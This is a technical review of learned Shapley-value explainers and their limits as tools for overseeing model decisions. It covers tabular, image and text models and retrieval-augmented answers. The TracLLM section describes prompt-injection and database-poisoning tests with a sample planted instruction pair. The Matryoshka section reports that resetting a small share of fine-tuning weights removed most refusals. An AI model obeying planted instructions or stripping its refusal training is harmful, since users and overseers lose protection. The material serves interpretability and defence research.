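Newer systems build the explainer into the predictor. *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) introduces ShapPFN, which adds Shapley value regression to a tabular foundation model, a network that can make predictions for new tables without retraining. ShapPFN's scores account for about 96% of the variation in KernelSHAP's scores (R² = 0.963) and take 0.06 seconds to compute, compared with 610 seconds for KernelSHAP.

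*ExplainerPFN* (2026) trains on synthetic examples, then predicts Shapley values for unfamiliar datasets without access to the explained model. This makes it an odd choice for oversight, because two models that give the same outputs on the available data should get the same scores, even if one relies on gender and the other on a feature correlated with gender.

### Images

An image divided into a grid of 14 by 14 regions has 196 features and about $10^{59}$ subsets, so nobody can compute its Shapley values exactly. Even a close estimate takes a lot of compute. In the tests by Jethani and colleagues, KernelSHAP at its default setting took about 27 seconds per image on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. At that speed, a million samples for one image would take roughly three hours. They therefore used two substitute measures, which check whether an explainer finds the regions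 that matter for the prediction:

1. Record which class the explained model predicts for each of 1,000 images.
2. Rank the regions of each image by their attribution scores.
3. For the exclusion metric, remove regions starting from the top of the ranking, and track how often the predicted class stays the same. For the inclusion metric, start from an empty image and add regions in the same order.
4. Compute the area under each curve. A good explainer has a low exclusion area, because the prediction changes soon after the top regions disappear, and a high inclusion area, because a few regions are enough to restore it.

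For both curves, Jethani and colleagues used the predictions of a separate evaluation model, which they trained much like FastSHAP's surrogate.

| Method | CIFAR-10 exclusion (lower is better) | CIFAR-10 inclusion (higher is better) | Imagenette exclusion | Imagenette inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| KernelSHAP-S | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
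| GradCAM | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| CXPlain | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

Imagenette is a set of larger photographs in ten classes. KernelSHAP-S is KernelSHAP with FastSHAP's surrogate model as its value function, and GradCAM is a gradient method that scores image regions using a late layer of the network. FastSHAP scores best on exclusion but below KernelSHAP-S on inclusion. Jethani and colleagues conclude that FastSHAP is the most versatile method because it does well on both.

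The split result also shows that these metrics are a poor measure of accuracy in the strict sense. FastSHAP and KernelSHAP-S estimate the same Shapley values from the same surrogate. If both were exact, they would rank the regions identically and get identical areas, so at least one must be noticeably wrong. We can't tell which from the metrics, because each method wins once.

A method can do well on one metric and badly on the other when an image contains redundant evidence. Suppose a photograph shows two dogs, and either is enough for the model to predict "dog". An explainer that ranks one dog first and the other last scores very well on inclusion, because adding the first dog immediately restores the prediction. It scores very badly on exclusion, because the model keeps predicting "dog" until the second dog is removed. Exclusion is probably the more useful metric for oversight, because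 an overseer who wants to know all the evidence behind a decision needs an explanation that highlights both dogs.

Both metrics also use only the order of the scores, not their size. An explainer could rank a source tag first in every image without showing whether the tag contributes 2% or 60% of the prediction.

CXPlain's results suggest that the training target matters a great deal. CXPlain used the same network architecture as FastSHAP and took the same time per image, but it did worse on every measure, plausibly because its target misses redundant evidence. FastSHAP beat most of the other methods even when trained on a quarter of the Imagenette training images, and it remained competitive when trained on a tenth.

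Three years later, Covert and colleagues measured the error on Imagenette directly, using KernelSHAP with a million samples per image as the ground truth. They trained their explainer, a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches), on rough KernelSHAP labels that used as few as 512 samples each. Its error was similar to that of KernelSHAP with 10,000 to 40,000 samples per image, although its training labels used about a tenth as many samples or fewer. The explainer also worked on images outside its training set.

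A learned explainer can be more accurate than KernelSHAP even when both use the same total compute. Covert and colleagues compared running KernelSHAP with 2,440 samples per image against using 2,257 samples per image to produce training labels and the remaining compute to train an explainer. The explainer had lower error at every dataset size from 250 to 10,000 images, and its advantage grew with the size of the dataset. Anyone who has already computed rough attributions for a few hundred similar images can apparently improve them by training an explainer on them. The main practical difficulty is planning, because Covert and colleagues found no way to predict how much labeling compute a given accuracy will require.

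### Text

Text is harder for learned explainers. Yang and colleagues tested their explainer on Yelp reviews and on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where the model decides whether one sentence follows from the other. The table shows the average rank correlation with their reference attributions (the estimates from 25 random orders), where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

| Method | Yelp | MNLI |
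|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 200 samples | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 samples | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 samples | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| 3 random orders | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| 5 random orders | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| FastSHAP, adapted to text | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Learned explainer | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Learned explainer refined with 5 random orders | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| A second run of the reference method | 0.84 | 0.75 |

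The explainer is far more accurate than KernelSHAP at settings fast enough to run on every review, but less accurate than KernelSHAP at slower settings. On Yelp, it is about as accurate as sampling three random feature orders. Sampling 25 orders took 184 seconds, so three should take about 22 seconds, while the explainer takes less than 0.05 seconds. But an overseer with time to sample five orders per review gains only 0.02 in accuracy by starting from the explainer's scores.

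Some of the shortfall comes from noise in the reference, since two runs of it correlate at only 0.84 on Yelp. A standard statistical correction for this noise raises the explainer's correlation from 0.61 to about 0.67, so most of the shortfall remains. The correlation may also understate the explainer's accuracy on important words, because it gives the order of "the" and "of" as much weight as the order of "delicious" and "slow". To test the top of the ranking, Yang and colleagues masked the highest-scored 1% to 20% of the words and measured how much the classifier's accuracy fell. As before, the explainer found more influential words than KernelSHAP with 200 samples and fewer than KernelSHAP with 2,000.

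The reported squared errors, which make the explainer look much more accurate than its rank correlation does, should not be taken at face value. Yang and colleagues list its mean squared error on Yelp as 0.0000045, less than a thousandth of the error for KernelSHAP with 8,000 samples, even though KernelSHAP ranked the words better. Two runs of the reference method differ by 0.0066 on the same measure. Random noise in the reference accounts for half of that difference, so no explainer should be able to get below about 0.0033 on reviews it has not seen. The most likely explanation is that the explainer's scores were on a different scale. Yang and colleagues treat the rank correlation as the main result.

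The scores also vary with the explainer's random seed and training data. When Yang and colleagues trained several explainers on the same data with different random seeds, the correlation between their scores was 0.76 on Yelp and 0.77 on MNLI. When they trained each explainer on a random tenth of the data, the correlation fell to 0.40 on Yelp and 0.45 on MNLI.

For text that a language model generates, the best results come from AT2, which weighs the model's attention heads. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested it on news summaries and on questions about supplied documents, with 400 examples from each dataset. They used two measures:

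- The top-5 drop removes the five highest-scored sources and measures how much less likely the model is to give the same response.
- The linear datamodeling score removes many random sets of sources. It predicts the effect of each removal by adding up the scores, then computes the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects.

On both measures, AT2 was about as good as fitting a separate linear model to each response, which needs at least 32 forward passes to reach similar accuracy. AT2 consistently beat gradients and plain averages of the attention weights. On one model, Phi-3.5-mini, the averages did badly but AT2 still worked well. The same pattern held when the methods attributed a reasoning model's answers to its intermediate reasoning.

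The datamodeling score is close to what AT2 learns to maximize, so a good result there is not very surprising. A more independent test used HotpotQA, where each question requires two passages hidden among irrelevant ones. Keeping only the passages that AT2 scored highest improved the model's answers more than pruning with 32 ablations per question did. This is encouraging, although finding helpful passages is easier than finding improper evidence. The largest language model in these tests, Llama-3.1-8B, is also much smaller than today's leading models.

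### When does training pay off?

If training takes $T$ minutes, and scoring one input takes $c$ minutes with the explainer and $c'$ with the alternative, then the explainer breaks even after

$$n = \frac{T}{c' - c}$$

inputs. On CIFAR-10, Jethani and colleagues spent 694 minutes on training. FastSHAP then scored 1,000 images in 0.04 minutes, compared with 454 for KernelSHAP, so it breaks even after 694 / 0.454, or about 1,500 images. GradCAM needs only 0.38 minutes per 1,000 images. Against GradCAM, FastSHAP saves about a third of a minute per 1,000 images and breaks even after about 2 million.

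| Alternative | Break-even on CIFAR-10 | Break-even on Imagenette |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP-S | 720 images | 125 images |
| KernelSHAP | 1,500 images | 134 images |
| Integrated gradients | 800,000 images | 170,000 images |
| GradCAM | 2 million images | 560,000 images |

KernelSHAP-S also needs a surrogate, so its figures include only FastSHAP's additional training and are lower than they would be with the full training time. Training was shorter on Imagenette, at 146 minutes, because it has fewer training images.

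FastSHAP is an easy choice for someone who wants Shapley values for more than a few thousand images. Speed is a poor reason to prefer it to a gradient method, so the choice there should depend on quality, where FastSHAP's advantage varies by dataset. On exclusion, it clearly beats GradCAM on CIFAR-10 (0.42 against 0.52) but barely does on Imagenette (0.51 against 0.52). GradCAM also requires access to the network's internals.

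The same calculation for AT2 gives about 2,000 responses, because training AT2 takes 64,000 forward passes and the method it matches takes at least 32 per response. The count restarts whenever a change to the explained model forces the developer to retrain the explainer.

### Exact methods and fitted rankings

For some kinds of model, nobody needs a learned explainer because exact Shapley values take little time to compute. Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues (2026), in *QuadraSHAP*, describe a method for models whose value function is a product with one factor per feature, or a weighted sum of such products. In the simplest case,

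$$v(S) = \prod_{j \in S} u_j$$

Suppose a late payment multiplies an applicant's odds of default by 4 and high debt multiplies them by 2. Starting from odds of 1, the value is 4 with only the late payment, 2 with only the debt, and 8 with both. The usual formula would average over every subset of features, but the product structure turns this into a single integral:

$$\phi_i = (u_i - 1)\int_0^1 \prod_{j \neq i}\big(1 - t + t\,u_j\big)\,dt$$

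Here $t$ is the probability that each other feature is already present, so the expected factor for feature $j$ is $1 - t + t u_j$. Averaging over $t$ from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley weights. The late payment gets $3\int_0^1 (1 + t)\,dt = 4.5$ and the debt gets $1\int_0^1 (1 + 3t)\,dt = 2.5$. They sum to 7, the difference between 8 and 1.

With $d$ features, the function inside the integral is a polynomial of degree at most $d - 1$. Gauss–Legendre quadrature integrates it exactly by evaluating it at about $d/2$ points. Fewer points give an approximation, and Mohammadi and colleagues prove an error bound that a program can compute in advance. The user sets a tolerance, and the method uses enough points to guarantee that no feature's score is off by more than that.

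For a model of patient survival with 396,065 features, the exact calculation took 311 seconds per patient. With a tolerance of one in a million, the calculation took 0.36 seconds and used 41 to 53 points instead of 198,033. The guarantee doesn't cover rounding errors or error from using a small sample of background data.

The method covers logistic regression and naive Bayes (if the overseer accepts scores for the odds rather than the probability), several other regression and survival models, some kernel methods, and ensembles of decision trees. Many systems for credit, insurance and medical risk use these models. In two of FastSHAP's tabular tests, on the census and bankruptcy data, the models being explained were tree ensembles. Someone who wants interventional scores for such models should compute them exactly.

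The result doesn't apply to language models or image classifiers, because neural networks generally don't have this product structure. The method also supports only fixed baselines and interventional averages, so an auditor who needs the conditional average still has to estimate it.

Another recent method, *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), learns one attribution score for each component inside a language model, such as an attention head or a neuron. At every training step, it draws a random number $k$ and lets roughly the $k$ highest-scored components run as usual. It replaces the other components' activity with their activity on an altered prompt, then adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its original answer. Because $k$ varies, the method learns a full ranking of components from most to least important.

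The rankings are good. The method has the highest average score on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, at 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. The benchmark tests whether a small set of components can reproduce a model's behavior. Arora and colleagues also ranked the changes in weights between the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and the version trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Resetting the top-ranked 1% of the weights to their base values removed most refusals, while accuracy on a mathematics test fell only from 81.0% to 79.5%.

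However, the scores are computed for a task and dataset and are the same for every input, so the method is not a learned explainer in the sense that a monitor needs. The scores could show that an attention head matters for screening résumés, but not whether today's decision about one applicant depended on gender. Arora and colleagues suggest, as future work, training a network to produce scores for individual examples. For now, their method is more useful for deciding where to look inside a model than for checking its outputs one by one.

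### Average error and rare failures

Apart from QuadraSHAP's guarantee, the accuracy figures for all these methods are averages over inputs, which only weakly limit the worst-case error. FastSHAP's average distance from the true scores on the census data was 0.023. The average would be the same if the explainer were off by 0.5 for 4.6% of people and exact for everyone else. Real errors are unlikely to be so concentrated, but the average can't rule it out.

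Averaging can also hide failures within a benchmark score. Arora and colleagues point out that the main metric of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark has no upper limit, so very high values for large sets of components can offset poor values for small sets. They added a second metric for this reason.

The test sets are also too small to reliably include the rare failures that matter most to a monitor. If one decision in 10,000 rests on improper evidence, a random sample of 1,000 inputs, as in FastSHAP's image tests, has about a 10% chance of including one. For the 400 examples per dataset in AT2's tests, the chance is about 4%. Raising it to 95% would take 30,000 examples, and computing reference attributions for them would take about 1,500 GPU hours at the speed of Yang and colleagues' method. A developer would learn more by testing the explainer on a few hundred cases where the model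 is known to rely on improper evidence and reporting the error rate on those cases separately.

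## What can an accurate attribution tell an overseer?

If a learned explainer reproduces its reference attribution perfectly, an overseer can get exact scores for every decision with very little compute. The scores are most useful for questions close to the one they were computed to answer, such as whether a chatbot would have given the same answer without a certain web page. They are a poor guide to how the model would respond to other changes, and they don't show whether the evidence it used was appropriate.

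### Detecting unfamiliar data

A deployed model often receives data unlike its training data, and nobody can measure its accuracy right away because the correct answers are not in yet. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, proposed monitoring its attributions instead:

1. Compute Shapley values for held-out examples of the original data and for the new data.
2. Train a simple classifier, such as logistic regression, to tell the two sets of attributions apart.
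3. Measure how well it does on examples it has not seen. If it does no better than chance, the model is using its features in the same way as before.

The classifier's coefficients also show which features account for the difference.

Monitoring attributions can work better than monitoring predictions. For example, a model might add two numbers. In the original data, the first number lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 1 and 2, and in the new data the ranges are swapped. The predictions have the same distribution, but the attributions of both features have changed. Monitoring the inputs has the opposite problem, since it raises an alarm even when the only feature that changes is one the model ignores, whose Shapley value stays at zero.

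In one test, Mougan and colleagues trained a model on the product of two independent features, then gave the features a correlation of 0.2. Standard tests on each feature separately found no shift (p = 0.33 and p = 0.60), while the same tests on the Shapley values gave p-values below $10^{-147}$. This result is less impressive than it looks, because even a small change produces a tiny p-value with 50,000 samples on each side, and a classifier trained on both input features together also detects the shift. The advantage of attributions over that classifier is that they don't react to features the model doesn't use.

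They also tried the method on census data, using a model trained on 2014 data from California to predict whether a person's commute takes more than 20 minutes. In the 2018 data, the detected shift was smallest for California and largest for Puerto Rico, where citizenship status contributed most to the shift.

These attributions were computed with an algorithm that is fast for decision trees, not predicted by a learned explainer. Mougan and colleagues leave images and text as an open question. A learned explainer would make the method fast enough to use there, but it would have to be accurate on the same unfamiliar inputs that the method is supposed to detect.

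An alarm also doesn't mean that the model has become less accurate, and accuracy can fall without triggering one. If a recession makes applicants with the same finances more likely to default, the inputs, predictions and attributions can all stay the same while the predictions become wrong. The method compares whole batches of data, so it would not identify a single bad decision.

### Finding the knowledge behind an answer

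Learned attributions have a more direct use in question answering, where a model may draw on retrieved passages, supplied documents and its own notes. *Knowledge Dependency Estimation for Reliable Question Answering* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains an explainer, Knot, to predict how much an answer depends on each of these items. Knot is an input-only explainer that reads the question and the items, about 11 per question.

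To create the training labels, Tong and colleagues removed up to 12 different sets of items per question and ran the answering model again. The label for a removed set $S$ is

$$0.4 \times (\text{drop in correctness}) + 0.6 \times (\text{change in the answer})$$

Knot has to deal with items that overlap. It gives each item $i$ a number $a_{ir}$ between 0 and 1 for each of 30 hidden factors $r$, and combines the items in a removed set as

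$$v_r(S) = 1 - \prod_{i \in S}(1 - a_{ir})$$

If two passages each cover a factor to a degree of 0.8, removing both gives 0.96 instead of 1.6. The predicted effect is a weighted average over the factors, which is then rescaled. The formula sensibly avoids counting the same evidence twice, but it handles backup evidence poorly. If two passages state the same fact, removing either may change nothing while removing both changes the answer. The formula can only make the joint effect smaller than the sum of the separate effects, so anything above that sum has to come from the rescaling.

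The table shows how well several methods predicted the effect of removing a set of items, on 500 sampled questions.

| Method | Rank correlation with measured effect | Mean absolute error | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knot | 0.72 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Regression on word features | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Shapley values, 16 random orders | 0.58 | 0.27 | 193 |
| Asking a language model to rank the items | 0.48 | 0.40 | 1 |
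| Removing one item at a time | 0.26 | 0.39 | 13 |

Knot beats Shapley sampling here partly because Tong and colleagues trained it to predict this quantity. For ranking single items by their effect on the live model, they treat Shapley sampling with enough samples as the upper reference, and Knot only as the best method that needs no extra calls.

The second row is more worrying for oversight. Tong and colleagues trained this regression on the same labels as Knot but gave it only simple word features, such as the overlap between the question and each passage. It still achieves most of Knot's accuracy. An explainer can evidently do well by learning which passages usually matter, but an overseer is looking for the cases where the model relied on something unusual.

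Tong and colleagues also used the scores to find wrong answers. For each question, they measured how the answer changed without Knot's two highest-scored items and how well it held up with only those two. Among the 10% of answers that looked most fragile, 70% were wrong, 3.33 times the overall error rate. That implies an overall error rate of 21%, so reviewing that tenth of the answers would catch about a third of the errors. This is useful for a monitor, but the fragility score requires running the answering model again for each question. The experiments cover only one answering model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

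### Tracing an answer to a planted passage

An attacker can control what a language model writes by hiding an instruction in a web page or document. After someone notices the bad output, attribution can help find the passage responsible. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this that computes its scores by querying the model, without a learned explainer.

Computing Shapley values for hundreds of passages takes too long, so TracLLM narrows the search. It splits the context into a few groups, scores each group, keeps the $K$ highest-scoring groups and splits those in half, then repeats the scoring and splitting until each group contains a single passage. For $n$ passages and $e$ random orders, the number of queries grows with $K e \log n$ instead of $e n$.

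TracLLM also changes how the scores are averaged. Suppose one planted text reads "The favorite phrase of Bob is 'Pwned!'" and another tells the model to output Bob's favorite phrase. Neither does much alone, so each makes a large contribution only in the orders where the other is already present. TracLLM averages only the largest contributions, for example the top 20%, so that the uninformative orders don't dilute the score. The results are no longer true Shapley values and may not add up to the right total, but that hardly matters when the aim is to find the texts responsible for an output.

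Wang and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B. In the injection test, they hid five copies of a malicious instruction in each document and divided the document into 100-word passages. In the poisoning test, they added five false texts per question to a database, and the model received 50 texts retrieved from it. The table shows results for one dataset from each test. Precision is the share of reported passages that were malicious, and recall is the share of malicious passages that the method reported.

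| Method | Injection: precision / recall | Seconds | Poisoning: precision / recall | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracLLM | 0.94 / 0.77 | 404 | 0.89 / 0.89 | 144 |
| Each passage alone | 0.94 / 0.77 | 4 | 0.87 / 0.87 | 2 |
| Shapley values, few orders | 0.68 / 0.55 | 456 | 0.82 / 0.82 | 152 |
| Asking the model to cite its sources | 0.22 / 0.17 | 2 | 0.74 / 0.74 | 1 |
| Removing one passage at a time | 0.17 / 0.13 | 192 | 0.24 / 0.24 | 33 |
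| Gradient | 0.06 / 0.04 | 9 | 0.11 / 0.11 | 2 |

The detection rates are high, but the simplest method nearly matches them with about a hundredth of the computation. That method, "each passage alone", gives the model one passage at a time and measures how likely it is to produce the bad answer. It works because every planted text in these tests could cause the bad answer by itself. Removing one passage at a time fails because the other planted texts can still cause that answer. TracLLM's extra computation should help against attacks that spread an instruction over several passages, like the one about Bob. Wang and colleagues prove that TracLLM finds all the responsible texts if every one of them is necessary or if any one is sufficient, provided the Shapley values are exact and $K$ is large enough. Real attacks may well fall between those two cases.

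These tests don't show that the method could work as a monitor. Every test case contained a successful attack, and the method always reports $K$ passages, so it would flag $K$ harmless passages in an ordinary document. Somebody therefore has to know that the answer is bad before starting the trace.

Later methods try to reduce the computation required. *AttnTrace* (2025) uses attention weights, because TracLLM can take hundreds of seconds for a single response. *TRACE* (2026) traces failures in agents, which may come from a prompt, a tool definition, a stored skill or a knowledge base. It shows a language model all the sources the agent used and asks which one introduced the error. This matched the accuracy of iterative methods with a sixteenth of the calls. However, the result is a language model's judgment, not a measurement of what happens when a source is removed. The poor results for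 self-citation in the injection test are a reason for caution, since a malicious passage can mislead a model that reads it.

### What an exact score can't reveal

All these uses concern what happens when evidence is missing or how attributions vary across a dataset. An overseer may also want to know how the model would respond to a different change, for example whether a slightly higher income would have reversed a rejection. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques et al., 2022) proves that even exact attributions can be no better than guessing for such questions.

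Their theorem has four premises:

- The attribution method is complete, so its scores add up to the output minus the baseline output.
- It is linear, so if one model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs.
- The possible models are flexible enough to behave one way near the input and another way elsewhere. Neural networks easily satisfy this.
- The question concerns the model's behavior near the input, and the overseer has only the attribution to answer it with.

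Shapley values and integrated gradients satisfy completeness, which means that the feature scores sum to the difference between the model's output and its output at a baseline. Scores that meet this condition can still fail to show whether a small increase in a feature would raise or lower the output. Suppose two loan models use a single feature, the applicant's savings, and the baseline is zero savings. Both give an approval probability of 0.2 at the baseline and 0.5 for an applicant with \$2,000. Under model A, the probability rises steadily with savings. Under model B, it rises to 0.7 at \$1,000 and then declines, passing through 0.5 at \$2,000. Completeness fixes the score for savings at 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 in both models. Saving a little more would help this applicant under model A and hurt them under model B, but an overseer could not tell from the score which would happen.

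Linearity extends the problem to many features. If a model adds up a separate function of each feature, $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$, then both Shapley values (with a fixed baseline) and integrated gradients assign

$$\phi_j = f_j(x_j) - f_j(r_j)$$

Changing the shape of $f_j$ between the baseline $r_j$ and the input can produce any score without changing how the model behaves near the input. Even a score of zero therefore doesn't show that the model is insensitive to small changes in feature $j$. If $f_j$ rises and then falls back to its baseline value, the score is zero even if $f_j$ is very steep at the input.

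Now suppose the overseer uses some rule to turn attributions into answers. Let sensitivity be the lowest probability of a "yes" among all models that have the behavior, and specificity the lowest probability of a "no" among all models that lack it. The theorem states that

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

Flipping a coin already achieves 1. The theorem covers the worst case, so it doesn't prove that attributions mislead about most real models. Experiments in the same paper, however, suggest that the problem isn't limited to contrived models. A perfect learned explainer would not solve it, because the reference attribution itself lacks the information.

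In a linear model, an overseer can still work out behavior near the input from the attribution score and the distance to the baseline, because the slope is the same everywhere. The plain gradient, by definition, measures the effect of very small changes. For everything else, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what question to ask and then running the model on changed inputs. For example, to find out whether a résumé screener would have scored an applicant differently with another gender, an overseer can change the gender and run the screener again.

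Testing one feature directly takes one extra run, so an attribution is probably most useful when an overseer has a hundred fields, or a thousand passages, and doesn't know which one to change. The attribution can suggest candidates, and direct tests can confirm them. This removes false alarms but doesn't catch features that wrongly received a low score.

### Recognizing improper evidence

An overseer also has to recognize a problem when an attribution highlights it. The source tag on the horse photographs was an easy case because a tag is obviously not part of a horse. Adebayo and colleagues made the general point in the title of a 2022 paper, *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. Overseers can check the score of a feature they already suspect more easily than they can notice an unexpected feature.

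A highlighted region may not even identify the evidence the model used. *Signal or noise?*, a later evaluation of attribution methods on neural networks that classify electrocardiograms, gives the example of a map that highlights the T-wave, one part of the heartbeat signal. The model could be using the wave's height, its shape or its timing relative to another part of the signal. If only one of these is medically sound, an overseer can't tell from the map whether the model is using that one.

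Sometimes a high score on a sensitive feature is a good sign. Suppose an employer's past pay depended on ability plus a bonus for men, and a model estimates ability from past pay. An accurate model has to subtract the bonus, so it needs the applicant's gender, even if gender is unrelated to ability. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports that Shapley values, LIME, integrated gradients and several other popular methods all give importance to suppressor variables. The scores are correct about what the model uses. But in this case, an overseer who penalizes any reliance on gender would penalize the model for correcting a bias.

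If two features carry nearly the same information, one model may rely on the first and an equally accurate model on the second. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can then be faithful to each model, stable across models and complete (ranking every pair of features). A complete ranking that is faithful to both models has to put the two features in opposite orders for the two models, so it isn't stable.

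The electrocardiogram networks varied in much the same way. Networks trained on the same data with different random seeds were all accurate, but the correlation between their attribution maps was only 0.52. This is a problem for a doctor who wants to learn which part of a heartbeat indicates disease. It is less of a problem for an overseer, who wants the scores to differ when two models rely on different things. But an overseer who audits one trained network learns little about another, even when both have the same accuracy.

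### Scores for generated text

Language models add further ambiguity. In the earlier translation example, the credit for "noir" depended on which tokens were eligible. Nguyen argues that an attribution for generated text has no fixed meaning until the researcher has specified five things, which together make up an "attribution contract":

- the number that the attribution explains, such as a token's probability
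- what stays fixed
- the output in question, such as one token or a whole answer
- the process that generates the text
- the features that can receive credit

These choices change the results considerably. Nguyen tested them with integrated gradients on OLMoE-1B-7B, a small language model, using 120 factual questions. Holding the model's earlier tokens fixed, so that only the prompt could receive credit, changed nearly half of the five highest-scored prompt tokens. Using the logarithm of a token's probability instead of the probability itself also changed the rankings of the prompt tokens. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.47, even though both measures always put possible next tokens in the same order.

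If a learned explainer is trained on labels that explain the next token, but the overseer reads its scores as an explanation of the whole answer, making the explainer more accurate won't correct that misreading.

The same experiments show that a method's theoretical guarantees may not hold in practice. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. As integrated gradients moves from the baseline to the input, the model switches subnetworks, and the output jumps in ways the gradient doesn't capture. With 200 steps, the sum of the scores differed from the total it should equal by a median of 47%. Keeping the choice of subnetworks fixed reduced the error to 17%.

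The method's scores do not add up to the total that completeness requires, so Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, which assumes completeness, does not strictly apply to it. That is not evidence that the scores can answer the questions the theorem is about. The scores were still informative about the effect of removing tokens. For 91% of the generated tokens, deleting tokens in the order of their scores affected the output more than deleting them in random order. How far the scores missed their total was only weakly related to how well they did on this test.

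#### Influence through earlier tokens

Holding the earlier tokens fixed can hide an input's influence when the model reasons in several steps. Suppose a résumé screener first writes that an applicant "lacks leadership" because of the applicant's gender, and then writes "reject" because of that sentence. If the sentence is held fixed, gender gets little credit for the rejection. Making the sentence eligible for credit doesn't solve the problem, because the sentence then gets most of the credit and the overseer still sees little sign of gender.

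Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, address this with a method called CAGE, which follows influence through the generated text. It applies an ordinary attribution method at every step, sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest so that each step's scores sum to 1. These become the entries of a matrix $A$, where $A_{ij}$ is the direct influence of token or sentence $j$ on $i$. Adding up all the direct and indirect routes gives the total influence:

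$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

Suppose "reject" in the example depends 80% on the leadership sentence and 20% on the applicant's experience, and the leadership sentence depends 90% on gender and 10% on experience. The usual method counts only direct influence from the prompt, which gives gender 0 and experience 0.2. CAGE gives gender 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and experience 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28.

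Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five attribution methods on versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They measured coverage on math problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in. Coverage is the fraction of necessary sentences that received 0.5 to 1.5 times an equal share of the credit. CAGE improved coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average. They also removed sentences in order of their scores and measured how quickly the original output became less likely. CAGE did better in every comparison, with average gains of 16% on the math problems and 11% on two other datasets for the larger models.

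Ignoring the influence between generated tokens loses information, but CAGE recovers only part of it. Its best coverage score was 0.64, and most were below 0.5. CAGE also sets negative scores to zero, which removes evidence that counted against the output. An overseer who asks why a model approved a dangerous request would not see which warnings in the prompt had counted against approval. Walker and Ewetz report that keeping the negative scores made the results worse, because positive and negative influences cancel or grow unstable over many steps. Since the scores for each step always sum to 1, they show how the influence was divided but not how strong it was. CAGE is not a learned explainer, and it has to compute a separate attribution for every generated sentence, so tracing a long chain of reasoning takes a lot of computation.

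## What happens when the inputs or the model change?

A developer trains an explainer on one set of inputs and one version of the model it explains. After deployment, users may send different kinds of inputs, or the developer may fine-tune the model. FastSHAP's exactness theorem doesn't cover either change.

The training loss is an average over the training distribution, so errors on inputs that never occur in that distribution don't increase the loss. Two explainers that agree on every training input but give opposite scores everywhere else have the same loss, so if one is optimal under the theorem, the other is too. The loss also depends on the value function, and therefore on one version of the explained model. After that model is fine-tuned, an explainer can still be exact for the old version, which is no longer in use.

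### New kinds of input

This problem is older than most learned explainers. Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, point out that an explanation can match all of a model's predictions while being based on the wrong feature. Suppose income and savings always rise together in a bank's data, and the bank's model approves anyone with above-average savings. An explanation based on above-average income would predict every decision correctly. If the bank then expanded to a region where income and savings are unrelated, the same explanation would predict only about half the decisions correctly.

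Lakkaraju and colleagues tested several methods on real changes in data. Each dataset covered two groups, such as defendants released on bail in two US states. They built explanations from one group, then measured fidelity (the share of inputs for which the explanation predicts the model's output) on both.

| Method | Bail: original / new group | School records | Health records |
|---|---|---|---|
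| LIME | 0.79 / 0.64 | 0.68 / 0.57 | 0.81 / 0.69 |
| SHAP | 0.76 / 0.66 | 0.67 / 0.59 | 0.83 / 0.68 |
| MUSE | 0.75 / 0.59 | 0.66 / 0.51 | 0.79 / 0.61 |
| ROPE | 0.82 / 0.77 | 0.73 / 0.71 | 0.84 / 0.78 |

LIME fits a simple linear model around one prediction, SHAP is based on Shapley values, and MUSE produces if-then rules. These three lost 12% to 23% of their fidelity on the new group. ROPE, the researchers' own method, lost 3% to 7%. It looks for the explanation $E$ with the lowest loss $\ell$ when someone shifts each input by the most damaging amount $\delta$:

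$$\min_E\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\delta}\; \ell\big(E(x+\delta),\, f(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

None of these methods is a learned explainer, and fidelity in this sense doesn't show whether the feature scores are right. But a developer could borrow ROPE's idea and train an explainer on deliberately shifted inputs. It would be hard to choose the right shifts in advance. ROPE's shifts are small changes to a few features, and training on them would not prepare an explainer for a new type of document.

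For text, Yang and colleagues trained a classifier and an explainer on Yelp reviews, then applied both to SST-2, a dataset of sentences from movie reviews. The explainer's rank correlation with the reference attributions fell from 0.61 on Yelp to about 0.50 on SST-2. This drop understates the loss, because SST-2 is probably an easier test. KernelSHAP reached 0.46 there with only 100 samples, compared with 0.51 on Yelp with 2,000. The explainer therefore replaces far less sampling on SST-2 than on Yelp. Yang and colleagues advise against explaining predictions on unfamiliar data without checking the explanations.

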